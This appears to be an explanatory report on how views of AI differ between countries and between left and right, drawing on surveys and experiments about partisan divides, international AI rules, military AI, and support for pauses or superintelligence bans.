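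A pattern among individuals can even reverse between countries. Richer people accept AI more, but richer countries accept it less. Both can be true at once. Suppose 60% of low earners and 80% of high earners accept AI in a poor country, compared with 30% and 50% in a rich one. High earners accept AI more within each country, but the poor country accepts it more overall. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* suggests that rich countries are warier because generative AI can do many of the service jobs that are common there. That affects high and low earners alike, so it could lower acceptance across the whole country without changing which group accepts AI more.

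Flanders and Nungsari compared three sets of countries. In the set that includes the United States, Japan and Sweden, people one standard deviation higher in science optimism were 14.3 percentage points more likely to think AI was good. Within the set made up of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, there was no clear link in either direction. Science optimism was low in those four countries, yet 65.7% of people there with a view of AI thought it was good, more than in either of the other sets. Concluding from these averages that doubting science makes people like AI would be an example of the *ecological fallacy*, which is assuming that a pattern between countries also holds between the people in them.

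The link between democracy and wariness of AI can mislead in the same way. More democratic countries may be warier of AI, but some evidence suggests that individuals who worry about its effect on jobs are less satisfied with democracy. LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries, in which those who thought AI was replacing human labor were less satisfied with democracy. *Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* (2026) reports experiments by the same researchers on 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Participants who read that AI replaces jobs reported a greater loss of trust in democracy than those who read that it creates them.

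Comparisons between countries can also mislead about left and right. India has a right-wing government and a public that is fairly optimistic about AI, but the optimists aren't necessarily the Indians on the right.

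## Why does AI divide left from right in some countries and not in others?

Party leaders probably explain more of the difference than data centers, layoffs or political values do. Americans split over AI along party lines only after Republican leaders embraced it. But leaders don't explain everything, since in Britain the left was more negative about AI even while a left-of-center government was promoting it.

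An explanation has to identify something that differs between countries where left and right disagree about AI and countries where they agree. If people everywhere fear for their jobs, that fear can't explain the difference. In the United States, the cause must also have changed after 2023, when the parties began to swap positions.

| Explanation | Where left and right should disagree |
|---|---|
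| Elite cues | Where party leaders disagree about AI in public |
| Own party in power | Everywhere, with the government's supporters warmer toward AI |
| AI companies and data centers | Near them, if one side's voters live closer or mind more |
| Job loss | Where one side's voters hold more of the jobs at risk |
| Distrust of technology billionaires | Where the billionaires take one party's side |
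| Older views of markets, nature and authority | Everywhere, in the same direction |
| English-language media | In English-speaking countries, following the United States |

### What changed in the United States

The timing fits the idea that voters take cues from political elites. Republicans were the party more worried about AI in 2023, but by 2026 Democrats were. In between, Trump returned to office and embraced the AI industry. Republicans' values and jobs can't have changed nearly as much in that time.

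The dates also fit the governing-party hypothesis, because Republicans had just regained power. An older survey helps separate the two explanations. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) cites a 2019 study by Zhang and Dafoe in which Democrats supported AI development more than Republicans did. Trump was president then too, so if holding power were enough to make a party's supporters favor AI, Republicans should have been more supportive. They were less supportive than Democrats during Trump's first term and under Biden, and overtook them only around Trump's second election victory. Trump signed an order promoting AI in 2019, but it got little attention, and most voters had no reason to connect AI with either party.

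AI companies' reputations shifted toward Republicans, except Anthropic's. According to The Washington Times (2026), Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products during their quarrel with the company over weapons and surveillance. If Republicans had simply come to like technology companies more, Anthropic should have benefited too, so voters seem to have noticed which companies Trump favored.

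Democratic strategists were also sending voters signals about AI. ITIF argued in March 2026 that progressives thought their best hope in that year's elections was a story about inflation, job losses and disruption. ITIF favors lighter regulation and meant this as criticism, but the strategy would have given Democratic voters a reason to see AI as a threat.

Voters can also change parties to match their views. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, describes the standard account of how race came to divide American parties, in which leaders took positions after 1964 and voters followed. He argues that voters also moved to the party they agreed with once leaders had made the differences clear. In the same way, technology enthusiasts may have become Republicans without changing their minds about AI.

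The arrival of new supporters probably doesn't fully explain why Republicans became less concerned about AI. The share who were mainly concerned fell from 59% to 50% in two years. To cause that drop on their own, new supporters would have to make up 15% of all Republicans if none of them were mainly concerned, or 31% if 30% of them were. Few parties replace so many of their supporters in two years.

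### Where Republican voters don't follow

Republican leaders seem to have calmed their voters about AI without convincing them that it needs no rules. In December 2025, Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, thought the order had made the parties' positions clearer. Yet six months later, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release, according to an AI Policy Institute poll described in the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

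Republican voters may reward politicians who disagree with Trump on AI. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with large samples in six states. Each person read about one candidate for Congress, with a randomly assigned party and position on AI, and said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters favored Republicans who wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about stopping states from regulating AI, but those in Michigan and Louisiana strongly opposed it.

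The Institute for Family Studies, which published the survey, campaigns to keep states free to regulate AI, and few voters of any party would defend companies that harm children. The survey also didn't mention Trump's position, and some Republicans might have answered differently if it had.

### Governing parties and the British exception

Outside the United States, the best evidence for the governing-party hypothesis comes from a 2025 survey of trust in AI regulation. Poushter and colleagues found that in most of the 25 countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their own country to regulate AI effectively. These governments included both left-wing and right-wing ones, so left-wing or right-wing values can't explain the pattern.

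Poushter and colleagues counted people who named no party as nonsupporters, which weakens the comparison. People with no interest in politics often distrust the government whoever runs it, so including them could widen the gap. Trusting the government to regulate AI is also related to liking AI, but isn't the same. In Greece, 51% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 16% of those who were mainly concerned. Poushter and colleagues didn't report whether supporters of governing parties were less concerned about AI itself.

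That distinction may explain part of the British case. A left-wing voter could trust a Labour government to regulate AI and still dislike software deciding who gets welfare benefits. Sippy and colleagues asked about particular uses of AI, while the governing-party pattern in Pew's survey was about regulation, so both results could be right.

British voters have also heard less disagreement about AI from their leaders. The Conservative government that lost power in 2024 had promoted AI, and so did Labour after it. Because both parties sent similar messages, voters may have judged AI by their views of welfare, policing and banks. This would explain why left and right differed widely on AI in welfare but hardly at all on language models. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the gap on language models should widen when British parties start to disagree about AI, if they ever do.

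The dates make it harder to believe that the British left instead picked up its views from American media. Sippy and colleagues published their results in July 2025, a month after Pew had found Democrats and Republicans equally concerned, so the British left wasn't copying an existing American gap, though it might still have been reading American essays about AI.

English-speaking countries don't stand out in Pew's results on trust in American regulation either. Australia had the widest gap, with 53% of the right and 15% of the left trusting the United States to regulate AI. But the gap was wider in Spain, at 24 points, than in Britain, at 17. Shared media could help explain why English-speaking countries as a whole are gloomy about AI, but there is little sign that it determines how left and right differ.

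### Jobs, data centers and billionaires

Fear for one's own job doesn't explain the American gap well. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 27% of voters were fairly or very worried that AI would take their job within two years, but only about one in five college-educated voters were. College graduates lean Democratic, so education alone should make Republicans the more worried party. Yet Penta Group's *Both parties agree on AI, just not why* cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which Democrats were more worried about losing their own jobs, by 14 points. Party loyalty may shape fear of job loss more than the reverse.

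Age could explain a little of the party gap in the US, because young Americans lean Democratic and many expect AI to take jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise in concern came between 2021 and 2023, while concern among younger adults kept growing. But by June 2026 adults under 30 were only three points more concerned than adults as a whole, far too small a difference to produce a party gap of 20 points or more.

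Data centers make people angry about AI without dividing them much by party. Penta Group puts the party gap on where to build data centers at 11 points, less than half the gap in September 2026 on whether AI's risks are very serious. Towns in Republican states have also voted to restrict data centers. China has large AI companies and many data centers, and its public is among the most enthusiastic about AI in the world. Having the industry nearby may make people care more about AI, but it doesn't determine which side they take.

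Distrust of technology billionaires fits the American case better. Several of the richest technology executives attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, which gave Democrats who already disliked them another reason to dislike their products. But if wealth were the problem, Democrats should have turned against Anthropic as much as OpenAI. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that trust in technology companies was not significantly linked to support for regulating AI in the seven countries they studied. The left seems to mind billionaires most when they side with the right, and an executive's public appearance with Trump is also an elite cue.

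### Old values and a new issue

Political values that predate AI explain some of the differences in how people view its uses. People who worry about inequality have reason to dislike software that rejects welfare claims, and people who value order have reason to like facial recognition. The left-to-right order that Chueri and Törnberg found in parliaments is also consistent with this explanation.

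The same values can lead to different views in different countries, though. Jacobson and colleagues cite research in which American Democrats were more willing than Republicans to support police use of AI, including software that predicts crime, even though they trusted the police less. In Britain, the left was less favorable than the right to police facial recognition. Perhaps American Democrats hoped software would be less biased than police officers, while the British left feared it would be just as biased.

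Values may matter most once people connect AI to an old dispute. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed laws on AI. Early laws often had support from both parties, partly because neither had claimed the issue. They argue that a new issue can become partisan through how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who campaigns for it and which existing policy area it falls into. For example, a lawmaker could present a bill on hiring software as a way to help employers find good workers or as a civil rights measure, and presenting it as a civil rights measure would revive an old partisan dispute.

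Only about 2% of the legislators whom Jacobson and colleagues contacted took part, so the survey is weak evidence by itself. But other research also suggests that Republicans had no fixed position before their leaders took one. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that the share of Republican local officials who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 43% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. The share among Democrats also rose, from 75% to 84%.

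*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a more recent survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, suggests that voters already had the beliefs party leaders would need to make AI a partisan issue. The researchers asked people who would gain and lose from AI and sorted them into four groups by their answers, as Dolan (2026) explains in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. People who saw AI as a threat wanted policies to delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education. These beliefs lined up with party preferences, but a single survey can't show whether people took them from their party or chose a party that shared them.

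### An experiment in three countries

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether political messages change people's minds. It included 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and ran from October 10 to November 4, 2024, just before Trump's election.

Participants in the experiment were randomly assigned to read one of three short statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote automation and AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. Participants had to answer questions about the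 statement correctly before continuing.

Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, gave their reasons, and chose whether to sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how far each statement shifted answers from that group's, in percentage points.

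| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Gives job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear effect |

The pessimistic statement made more people want political action, but it didn't make participants more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements made them less willing. At the end of the survey, only about 3% of participants actually signed a petition on Change.org. Of those, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

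Battiston and colleagues describe AI as polarizing when there are many optimists and many pessimists. Their index is 4 × the optimistic share × the pessimistic share, so it equals 1 if people are split evenly between the two groups and 0 if either group is empty. Before reading anything, about 16% of people with a view were optimistic about AI's effect on jobs and 52% were pessimistic, which gives an index of 0.33. The index for the signatures on Change.org was about half that.

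The statements mostly reduced polarization in the petitions people were willing to sign. Compared with the group that read nothing, the polarization index was 0.095 lower after the balanced statement, 0.037 lower after the optimistic one, and 0.013 higher after the pessimistic one. The statements also tended to weaken people's earlier beliefs. For instance, the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had started out optimistic.

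This index doesn't measure the gap between left and right. It would be the same whether every optimist were right-wing and every pessimist left-wing, or optimists and pessimists were spread evenly across both sides. It also falls when nearly everyone becomes pessimistic, so a fall can mean that people agree more without having moved to the middle.

Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference in how people of different ideologies responded to the statements about AI. An experiment this large should have had a good chance of detecting a difference if left-wing and right-wing values made people respond differently to the same claims. But none of the statements came with a party label, so the experiment can't show how people respond when the speaker is Trump or a leader of the other side.

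In a study by Battiston and colleagues, the pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, where the increase could be due to chance. Battiston and colleagues call their results similar across the three countries, but the difference between Italy and Germany is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in willingness to sign petitions was clear only in the United States.

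When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their policy views. The effect of one speech by an unknown politician soon fades, but voters hear from real party leaders every week.

### Does the experiment still hold after 2026?

Battiston and colleagues concluded that politicians had good reason to hesitate before campaigning on AI, and that AI might not polarize people as earlier economic shocks had. For a while, American opinion fitted this. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026), based on a survey from October 2025, describes AI as "not a polarized issue", but five months later the parties were clearly divided.

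The forecast therefore failed in the United States, but the experiment's narrower finding may still hold. Arguments without party labels could make people more moderate even while arguments from party leaders polarize them. There were also early signs that the forecast might fail. The pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points among people over 65 and by 4.5 points among people with negative feelings toward technology. A campaign aimed at these voters could have worked even in 2024.

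Politicians also had more to gain than the experiment suggested. In ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, the political scientist Matt Levendusky sees "real potential rewards to either party" if it can convince the public that it has the right approach. Even among people who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

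The forecast has held up better in Europe, where parliaments still rarely discuss AI and work. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment in Germany or Italy, so it's unclear whether voters there would still respond the same way.

### Climate change and nuclear power

Climate change divided political parties in some countries long before it did in others. In the late 1990s, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with roughly two-fifths of Republicans. In those years, Al Gore and other Democrats campaigned for limits on emissions, while many Republican leaders and fossil fuel companies fought those limits.

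British voters had the same science but heard less disagreement about it from politicians. Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister, warned the United Nations about global warming in 1989, and in 2008 only a few members of parliament voted against a law requiring deep cuts in emissions. But in 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the law.

Proposed remedies can also divide people over how serious a problem is. People sometimes play down a problem because they dislike the solution, which psychologists call *solution aversion*. Many American conservatives disliked the taxes and regulations that climate campaigners wanted, which gave them a reason to doubt the danger. With AI, the same habit would lead people who dislike regulation to think AI is safe, and people who want to restrain big companies to think it is dangerous. It would also make the left more inclined to see AI as powerful,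 the opposite of what the left's critics describe.

Nuclear power is a closer parallel because it requires huge plants that neighbors often don't want. Its politics varied a lot between countries. The West German Greens grew partly out of protests against nuclear plants, and after entering government with the Social Democrats in 1998, they helped pass a law to close the plants. In France, the Communist Party and the CGT, a union federation that was strong in the electricity industry, supported nuclear power. In Sweden, the Social Democrats wanted more reactors, while Thorbjörn Fälldin of the rural Centre Party campaigned against them and became prime minister in 1976, leading a non-socialist coalition.

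The French Communists and Swedish Social Democrats supported nuclear reactors, which suggests that the left is not naturally suspicious of large, risky technologies. Their positions depended more on which parties they competed with, what their voters did for a living and whether they saw the industry as a national project. Lula in Brazil and Lee in South Korea have similarly treated AI as something for the state to build up.

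Opinion changed faster on AI than on either of these issues. The American parties took about a decade to move far apart on global warming. On AI, they went from a tie to a wide gap in less than a year, though the polls asked different questions.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Elite cues and older values hold up best in these tests, and they can work together. Values help to explain which uses of AI each side dislikes, while leaders can turn AI as a whole into a party issue. The governing-party hypothesis explains trust in regulation well, but has less support as an explanation of who likes AI. Job fears, data centers and shared media may make people across a whole country more worried, but there is little evidence that they divide left from right.

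Researchers could test most directly whether elite cues or values matter most by repeating Battiston and colleagues' experiment and randomly attributing the optimistic and pessimistic statements to Trump, a leading Democrat or nobody. If elite cues matter most, Republicans should move toward whichever statement is attributed to Trump, even the pessimistic one. If values matter most, the attribution should make little difference.

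A Democratic president who restricted AI would make it possible to tell whether Democrats' views of AI depend on having their own party in office or on what their leaders say about it. Democrats should become warmer toward AI in the first case and stay wary in the second. South Korea's 2025 election offers the opposite case, because power changed hands while what party leaders said about AI stayed the same.

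Another experiment may show whether people's views of AI depend on which part of their identity they have in mind. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which was due to run from August to November 2026, asks some Americans to reflect on their economic identity before they divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different effects of AI. If reflecting changes how they divide the money, politicians could probably shift opinion by presenting AI as an economic or a cultural issue.

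Pew may already have some of the data needed to test the party-switching explanation. It draws its American respondents from a panel it surveys regularly, so some of them probably answered the question about concern and excitement in both 2023 and 2025. Pew could check whether lifelong Republicans became less worried about AI or whether less worried people became Republicans.

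## Do people want international rules on AI, and does ideology predict it?

In most of the countries surveyed, people slightly prefer international rules on AI to national ones, but they care far more about whether the rules put safety first. Being left-wing or right-wing on economic questions makes little difference to either preference. Ideology matters more when pollsters name a regulator, such as the European Union or the United States, because people then also judge who would be in charge.

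### Choosing between two proposals

The best evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg, who surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They ran a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. One pair might look like this:

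| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop them | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where they would apply | National level | International level |

Someone who picks a national proposal that favors safety and puts governments in charge might want safety, trust governments more than companies, or dislike international rules, and we can't tell which from a single choice. But a computer randomly assigned the features of the proposals in about 128,000 pairs, so international proposals were as likely as national ones to favor safety and to put governments in charge. If people chose the international proposals more often, it must be because they were international.

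People also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, but the ratings are less informative than the choices. Even the less popular features got average ratings above the midpoint of 4, so most people seem to find almost any regulation acceptable. Forcing a choice shows which features they value more. People picked the first proposal 56% of the time, but this didn't favor any feature because random mixing put each one in both positions equally often.

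### Safety matters more than who makes the rules

People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Their preferences for governments over technology firms and for international over national rules were only about three points each.

These figures understate how often one feature beat the other. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. When the purposes differed, the safety proposal must have won about 61% of the time. By the same calculation, an international proposal beat a national one only about 53% of the time.

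The table shows each preference by country, in percentage points. A negative number means people tended to prefer the opposite, and an asterisk marks a result that could be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over technology firms | International over national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
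| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

People in five countries preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to share control because their countries have an advantage to protect. That is plausible, but Americans may just be less keen on international cooperation in general. Brazilians and Indians tended to agree that their country should work with others even if that meant giving up some sovereignty, while Americans' answers were more evenly spread.

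The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. This makes sense, because one country's rules can't protect its people from another country's weapons. But even for warfare, Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

Many people probably hadn't thought about the question before, and some may have been making up their minds as they answered. The three subjects came in random order, and the preference for international rules was 2.8 points stronger for the last subject than for the first. That difference is about as large as the average preference.

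Of the eight possible combinations of the features, the most popular was safety-first rules that governments develop internationally, which people chose about 59% of the time. The least popular, at 41%, was innovation-first rules that companies develop nationally. Lundgren and Tallberg consider this combination the closest to current American policy.

Adding up the Chinese results implies that respondents in China would choose the most popular combination overall, which is international, about 54% of the time, and a national version of it about 58% of the time. They therefore preferred national rules, but liked government control enough to choose an international proposal more than half the time if it had the other features they wanted. Respondents in the United States would choose the international version about 60% of the time, almost exactly as often as the national one.

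These results don't show how people would react to a real treaty. The survey described international rules only as "agreed internationally by many countries", so a respondent could have imagined a vague declaration or a treaty with foreign inspectors in data centers. The proposals also didn't mention costs or which countries would sign.

### Does left or right make a difference?

Lundgren and Tallberg expected left-wing people to prefer government rules to company self-regulation more strongly than right-wing people did. They found only a modest difference, and ideology didn't clearly affect the other two preferences.

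Ideology also made little difference to whether people thought AI required regulation at all. On a scale from 1 to 7, people on the left scored 0.09 points higher than those in the center, and people on the right scored 0.04 points lower, after Lundgren and Tallberg accounted for other traits. Both differences could be due to chance. People who saw AI as mainly a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as mainly an opportunity.

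Without adjusting for the other traits, the correlation between ideology and support for regulation was only 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. The unadjusted figure matters because one of those traits was how risky people thought AI was. If being left-wing makes people more worried, and worry makes them want regulation, adjusting for worry would hide that effect of ideology.

The correlation between ideology and perceived risk was slightly larger, at 0.10. People further right saw AI as slightly riskier, the opposite of the American pattern of 2026. But this figure mixes differences between countries with differences within them, so it doesn't show that the right was more worried in any particular country.

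Social position mattered more than ideology. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with 6,446 people who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for governments over companies was 8.6 points stronger. The two groups did not differ clearly on international rules.

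Views about national sovereignty did affect support for international rules. People who thought their country should cooperate on global problems, even if it lost some sovereignty, clearly preferred international rules for AI. Those who disagreed had almost no preference. This is unsurprising because the two questions are nearly the same, but it suggests that people judge international AI rules partly by their existing attitude toward cooperation. That attitude had almost no correlation with left-right position (−0.07).

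### Could the survey have missed an effect of ideology?

Lundgren and Tallberg's three questions about ideology were all economic, so the finding applies only to economic ideology. A voter who wants generous pensions and rejects every treaty would count as left-wing. Many supporters of Europe's nationalist parties hold views like these.

The question about sovereignty covers part of what nationalist parties and their opponents disagree about. So in countries where nationalism is central to being right-wing, ideology may predict support for international rules, even though views on taxes and ownership don't.

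Pooling seven countries could also have hidden left-right gaps within individual countries. The analysis allowed average support for regulation to differ between countries, but estimated a single left-right gap for all of them. If the left scored 0.4 points above the right in four countries and 0.25 points below it in the other three, the pooled gap would be about 0.12 points, almost the same as the 0.13 that Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates imply.

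Opposite gaps of this kind are possible. In the nine-country survey that Social Europe described, progressives in the United States and Britain were much more negative about AI than those in Hungary, Poland and Spain. But that survey covered whether AI was harmful, and people who disagree about harm may still agree on rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg's appendix breaks down the three preferences by country, and by country and subject together, but gives no results for left and right within each country. Someone with the data could easily calculate them. With about 2,000 respondents per country, roughly a third on the left and a third on the right, the margin of error for the left-right gap in support for regulation would be around 0.2 points in countries where the survey company didn't weight respondents heavily. That is precise enough to detect gaps of 0.4 points.

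Checking the American data would still only show opinion in December 2025. Polls did not show a wide gap between Democrats and Republicans in concern about AI until March 2026.

### Whose rules?

Ideology predicts people's views more clearly when they judge particular regulators. In early 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Poushter and colleagues report that the median share expressing trust was 55% for people's own country, 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

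About seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trusted the EU to regulate AI, but only about four in ten Italians and Greeks did. Outside Europe, 72% of Nigerians trusted it to do so, compared with 26% of Brazilians.

In some countries, people on the right trusted the EU less than people on the left did. The gap was especially wide in the Netherlands, where 85% of the left and 61% of the right trusted it. Europeans' trust in the EU also varied with their opinion of nationalist parties.

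| Party | Trust the EU on AI, among people favorable to the party | Among people unfavorable to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative for Germany | 43% | 78% |
| Sweden Democrats | 39% | 60% |
| Fidesz (Hungary) | 45% | 65% |
| Law and Justice (Poland) | 32% | 51% |
| Reform UK | 46% | 63% |
| Vox (Spain) | 50% | 65% |
| Greek Solution | 27% | 42% |
| National Rally (France) | 38% | 52% |
| Party for Freedom (Netherlands) | 60% | 72% |

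For nearly all of these parties, supporters trusted the United States to regulate AI more than other people in their countries did. In 15 of the 25 countries, the right as a whole also trusted the United States more than the left did. Pew didn't ask about ideology in India, Indonesia or Kenya, so the left and right can't be compared there.

Trust in the EU to regulate AI partly reflects people's overall opinion of the EU, and the same is true of trust in the United States. In Poland, 61% of people with a favorable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavorable view. People who don't know the EU's AI policy may still distrust it because they dislike other EU policies, such as those on migration.

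Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals didn't specify who would lead the international effort, which may explain why Pew found ideological gaps and they didn't. Left-wing and right-wing Europeans could both support shared rules but disagree about whether the EU or the US should write them.

Trust in China divides more clearly by age. In 19 countries, adults under 35 were more likely than those aged 50 and over to trust China to regulate AI, including in Spain, where 54% of the younger group and 21% of the older group did. Majorities in Nigeria, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa trusted China, but only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese people did.

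### What people accept in war

People who prefer international rules on warfare don't necessarily want armies to give up AI. In a January 2026 survey, Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries (Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland) to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

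| | Does not directly involve lethal force | Involves lethal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI supports decisions | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifying targets for future air strikes |
| AI recommends, people decide | Recommending evacuation routes during combat | Suggesting attack options during combat |
| AI acts on its own | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | Finding and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

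In every country, people found non-lethal uses of military AI more appropriate than lethal ones. The difference was largest in Europe and smaller in China and Taiwan, where people were more supportive of military AI overall. The fully autonomous lethal system was the least popular use everywhere, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

Jungherr and colleagues described the autonomous system as defensive, which probably made people more willing to accept it. They might be much less willing to accept one that searches for targets in another country.

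People's general opinion of AI was the best predictor of their support for its military uses. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of AI's perceived benefits to society went with 0.45 points more support. Hawkishness came next, at 0.17. Jungherr and colleagues measured it with statements such as that war is sometimes necessary to protect the country's interests. They didn't include left-right placement in their model, so we can't tell from the survey whether the right supports military AI more once hawkishness is taken into account.

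People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI (0.10 points). Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that some people fear AI because it is powerful and don't want rival countries to be the only ones with it. If so, worry about AI could increase support for an arms race instead of a treaty.

Another possible explanation is that some people tend to pick high numbers on any scale, which would make them look both worried about AI and supportive of its military use. This tendency could also explain why people in the survey with more confidence in international rules were more supportive of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues had expected people to want AI weapons more if they thought international rules were failing.

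People who thought machines should never make life-and-death decisions were less supportive than others of the autonomous lethal system, but about as supportive of the six uses taken together. A treaty banning only fully autonomous killing would therefore fit public opinion better than one banning military AI in general.

Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support, so most of the disagreement was among people in the same country. Some of the differences were related to national security concerns. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more were more supportive of military AI.

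### Pauses, bans and treaties

In a University of Maryland survey, Americans of both parties supported a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons (CISSM, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Most other American polls about stopping or slowing AI concern national laws.

In September 2026, Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. In a Data for Progress poll of just over 1,300 likely voters, reported by Common Dreams, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

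The party figures for Sanders's bill come from Data for Progress. Those for the last three proposals in the table come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), based on a June survey of 1,007 likely voters.

| Proposal | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 72% | 63% |
| Build no smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they control it | 84% | 83% |
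| Coordinate AI standards with allies | 55% | 49% |
| Restrict exports of AI software and hardware to adversaries | 61% | 72% |

These gaps are much smaller than the 24-point gap between the parties that same September on whether AI's risks are very serious. Republicans who are only somewhat worried about AI can still support strict rules. The six-point gap on working with allies could be due to chance in a survey of this size.

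Working with allies was the least popular of the 15 measures that the AI Policy Institute compared by party. Both Democrats and Republicans supported it less than rules the United States could adopt alone. Similarly, Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment clearly wanted safety but didn't mind whether the rules were national or international.

The 68% who supported Sanders's bill probably include many people who would accept a weaker measure. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's and mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban. A September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

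Opposition to superintelligence seems firmer. In a poll released by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters in an October poll opposed companies building superintelligence. Neither result shows whether people would want other countries to agree to the same limit.

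No published poll on an AI pause or treaty seems to give results by party in Britain, continental Europe, India or Brazil. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment is the closest substitute, but its proposals concerned how to regulate AI, and none would have stopped companies from building it.

China is the main uncertainty in the American results. Trump argues that slowing down would give China an advantage. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly under half of adults said competing with China should be a highly important goal of AI policy, far fewer than said so of keeping AI under human control. But people who rank control above competition may still oppose a pause by the US alone. Pollsters could ask voters whether they would support a pause if China joined it, and if China refused. The difference between the answers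 would show how much support for a pause in each party depends on an international agreement.

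## What do these differences mean for international safety agreements?

Disagreement between left and right is a much bigger problem for an ambitious AI safety agreement than for a modest one. Two governments can promise to warn each other about accidents even if their voters expect very different things from AI. Limits on the most powerful AI systems would need far more agreement, especially in the United States, where a treaty needs votes from both parties.

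### Bargaining abroad and at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a *two-level game*. A government bargains with other governments and must also win approval at home for the resulting deal. Its *win-set* is the set of deals it could get approved. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

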